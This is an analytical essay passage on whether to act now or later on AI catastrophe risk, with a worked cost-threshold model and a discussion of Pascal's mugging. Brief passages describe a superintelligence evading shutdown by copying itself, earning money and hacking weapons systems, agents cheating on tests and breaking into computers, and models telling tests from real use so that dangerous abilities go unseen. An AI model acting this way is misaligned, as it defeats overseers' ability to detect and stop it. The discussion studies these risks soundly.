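
Someone can give a future catastrophe its full weight, think it fairly likely, and still believe it is better to deal with it later, because an hour of work today may achieve less than an hour of work in ten years. In the formula for the weight of a concern, this is a doubt about *a*, how much action can change the outcome.

The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has worked on AI at Stanford, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution in Martian colonies, and others might ask how anyone could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work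 on that right now." His point was that nobody today would know how to prevent those deaths, not that later deaths matter less.

Part of his argument is out of date. He thought a dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and pointed out that machine translation was still far worse than human translation. Even Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, now gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. But early work could be unproductive even if the danger is only decades away.

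### Why later work might achieve more

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson makes the general case for waiting. He argues that people have usually controlled new systems by knowing in detail how they do particular jobs. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. He also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At a 5% return, $1 billion becomes about $2.7 billion in twenty years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with people in 1500, who could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons.

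Hanson sees why someone would act early if they expected one AI to overtake the rest of the world suddenly, because there might be no time to learn from earlier systems. He thinks such a jump is unlikely, given the history of innovation.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls nearsightedness the main problem with early work. A researcher might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe, then find that another danger was more urgent or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

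Ord still saw reasons to start some work early. Deciding what to work on, training people and raising money are all worth more if they happen early, and an hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in order, so hiring more people at the last minute may not help, though Ord was least certain about this reason.

Hanson was writing in 2014, when surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended leaving most of the specialist research until later. For anyone who accepts the more recent forecasts, that time has come. The details he wanted to wait for are also emerging, since researchers can now study agents that cheat on tests and break into other companies' computers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that safety research becomes more useful as superintelligence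 gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. These reasons for waiting were good in 2014 but are much weaker now.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Some people are willing to wait because they expect to have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from articles and interviews:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
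2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one." The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve us as long as it relied on us for electricity and chips, much as we need plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe out humanity. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

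Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares planning to switch it off with planning to beat AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, by putting stones on the right squares. Both arguments depend on the machine being that capable, and switching off a weaker AI may work.

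Deciding not to build such an AI is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, but tests may not always reveal a problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the International AI Safety Report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected.

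The argument also shows only that people could intervene, and intervening takes preparation. People can stop a dangerous system at a checkpoint only if someone has already developed a test that detects the danger and someone has the authority to act on the result. Anyone who relies on checkpoints therefore has a reason to fund that work now.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Russell replies to Ng that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start working on a solution, because we can't say in advance how long the work will take. He also thinks Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is misleading, since companies are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggests a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

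A dangerous AI is not certain to exist, however, so the asteroid 2024 YR4 is a closer match than Russell's, which is certain to hit. Astronomers at one point gave 2024 YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and it could have destroyed an area about 50 kilometres across. According to a University of Oxford article, the risk was uncomfortable enough to justify close monitoring but no reason to prepare for Armageddon. Further measurements soon ruled out an impact that year. Waiting was sensible because observations cost little and were certain to settle the question in time.

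On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel suggests that getting much greater clarity about a frightening new risk would have about a 90% chance of making us less worried. Climate scientists have models they can check and records of past temperatures, whereas people who study misaligned AI have to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may be very unlike future ones. So someone can coherently expect greater clarity to be reassuring and still worry more about AI than about other risks, because nobody has that clarity about AI yet.

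Economists have a standard argument for waiting when a decision is hard to reverse. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains, a firm considering an irreversible investment with an uncertain return should usually require more than a small expected profit, because committing now gives up the chance to learn more first. Precautions can be irreversible too. Nobody gets back the money spent on a programme that turns out to be unnecessary, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

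But building a dangerous AI is also irreversible if it leads to extinction, so the same argument favours waiting before building one. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. "Wait and see" can therefore mean delaying either the precautions or the AI, which are nearly opposite policies.

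Delaying superintelligent AI leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, as Bostrom argued in 2003. McAleese tries to compare this added risk with the safety gained by waiting. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural existential risk. Ord's estimates imply a risk of roughly 0.08% a year from everything except AI, which is still less than a tenth of the reduction McAleese expects from a year of research. The comparison depends heavily on his guess of one point a year, and if researchers have run out of useful work, delay gains nothing.

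Someone who supports a pause also has to decide when it should happen. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), postponing a short pause can make it more valuable but also delays the extra safety research people would do during it.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI catastrophe will happen in ten years or not at all, and nobody knows which. Governments can prevent it by acting now, at a cost of one year of everyone's income, a deliberately high figure. If they wait and the danger turns out not to be real, they pay nothing. If it is real and they get a clear warning in time, they can still prevent it with a rushed programme that costs five years' income. Without a warning, the catastrophe happens, and the loss is equivalent to a hundred years' income, roughly the value of the rest of a life in Jones's spending model.

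Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *w* the chance of a timely warning if it is, and *D* the discount factor. The expected cost of waiting is

*p* × *D* × [5*w* + 100(1 − *w*)]

Acting now costs 1, so it is better whenever

*p* > 1 / (*D* × [5*w* + 100(1 − *w*)])

With a 90% chance of a warning, the part in square brackets is 14.5. At a discount rate of 3%, *D* is 0.74, so acting now is better if the danger is more than 9.3% likely. The table shows how this threshold changes.

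| Chance of a timely warning | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Raising the discount rate from zero to 5% makes the threshold about 1.6 times as high in every row. Reducing the chance of a warning from 100% to 50% cuts the threshold to about a tenth. Even a drop from 100% to 90% changes the threshold as much as raising the discount rate from 3% to nearly 15%. For a danger ten years away, people who disagree about acting now should spend much more time debating warnings than discounting.

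But at a discount rate of 3% and with a 90% chance of a warning, it would be better to wait even if the danger were certain to arrive in a century. Ng's conclusion was therefore reasonable given his dates, at least for someone who discounts at that rate. Without discounting, the threshold stays at 6.9% however far away the danger is.

The example also assumes that early action always works. If it has a one in ten chance of addressing the right problem, the threshold rises from 9.3% to 93%. This is the best argument for waiting, but it applies mainly to expensive programmes. An early programme that cost a hundredth of a year's income would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.9%, even with the same one in ten chance of addressing the right problem.

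Governments can also pay for better warnings. Suppose the chance of a timely warning is 50%, and spending a tenth of a year's income on tests and monitoring would raise it to 90%. At a 3% discount rate, the best plan is to pay for the monitoring and delay the full programme if the danger is between about 0.4% and 8% likely. Doing nothing is better below that range, and starting the full programme now is better above it.

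Gans recommends something similar for AI in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. He prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. However, monitoring only helps if governments would act on what it reveals and the warnings are as reliable as governments believe. If a government believed it had a 90% chance of a warning when the real figure was still 50%, it would choose to wait at a 5% risk. The expected cost of waiting, including the monitoring, would be about two years' income, twice the cost of acting now.

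### Pascal's mugging

Even a tiny probability can pass a test like this if the possible loss is large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after the French mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven was worth betting on. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in a quadrillion, which makes the expected value 1,000 happy days, so he hands over his wallet.

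Something is clearly wrong with Pascal's reasoning, because anyone who reasons this way can lose everything to a stranger who promises a large enough reward. The mugger can increase the promised reward faster than Pascal's confidence in the promise falls.

The case for worrying about AI can come to depend mostly on the same arithmetic. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a thousand trillion would save a billion lives on average. A project that achieved this reduction would then be better than one certain to save a million people today, even though it would almost certainly make no difference.

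One response is to ignore probabilities below some very low limit. This justifies refusing Pascal's mugger, but any limit seems arbitrary, and small risks can add up. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore ten thousand separate risks of one in two million each, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 0.5%.

Another option is bounded utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. If no outcome can matter more than a trillion lives, a chance of one in a thousand trillion is never worth more than a thousandth of a life. The drawback is that, close to the limit, saving another trillion people hardly counts as an improvement.

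Some people accept the result and say that our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. They have to explain why they wouldn't give the mugger their wallet. They could say that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises. This is a good reply to the mugger, but it is weaker against Greaves and MacAskill because their population figures don't depend on anyone's promise.

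There is no exact probability at which the Pascal's mugging objection begins to apply, but a useful check is to count only people alive today and see whether the risk still warrants concern. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among today's 8 billion people would be eight, and only the vast future population could make the risk a priority. At one in a million, the expected number would be 8,000, which is worth some attention. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million per century, and governments pay to track them, though partly because smaller asteroids are also dangerous. At 0.1%, the expected number would be 8 million. An American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is also roughly 0.1%, and wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk is not considered a case of Pascal's mugging.

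If there is a 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. No sensible rule for ignoring small probabilities would exclude a 5% risk, and a cap on how much an outcome can matter would have to be implausibly low to make 8 billion deaths unimportant. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median estimate of 0.12%, which is far above the tiny probabilities at which the objection is strong.

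Someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion should also consider that they may have made a mistake. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least one in 10,000. bgarfinkel quotes a passage that makes this point about poorly understood dangers in general, where most of the risk may come from errors in the analysis.

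Another form of the objection is that one person's contribution may have only a minute chance of making a difference, even if the danger is likely. But that is true of most large projects, and we usually judge them by what all the contributions achieve together. If the risk is 5% and Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion of safety spending would achieve is right, such spending would save people alive today more cheaply than mosquito nets. This would not hold if their guess were a thousand times too high.
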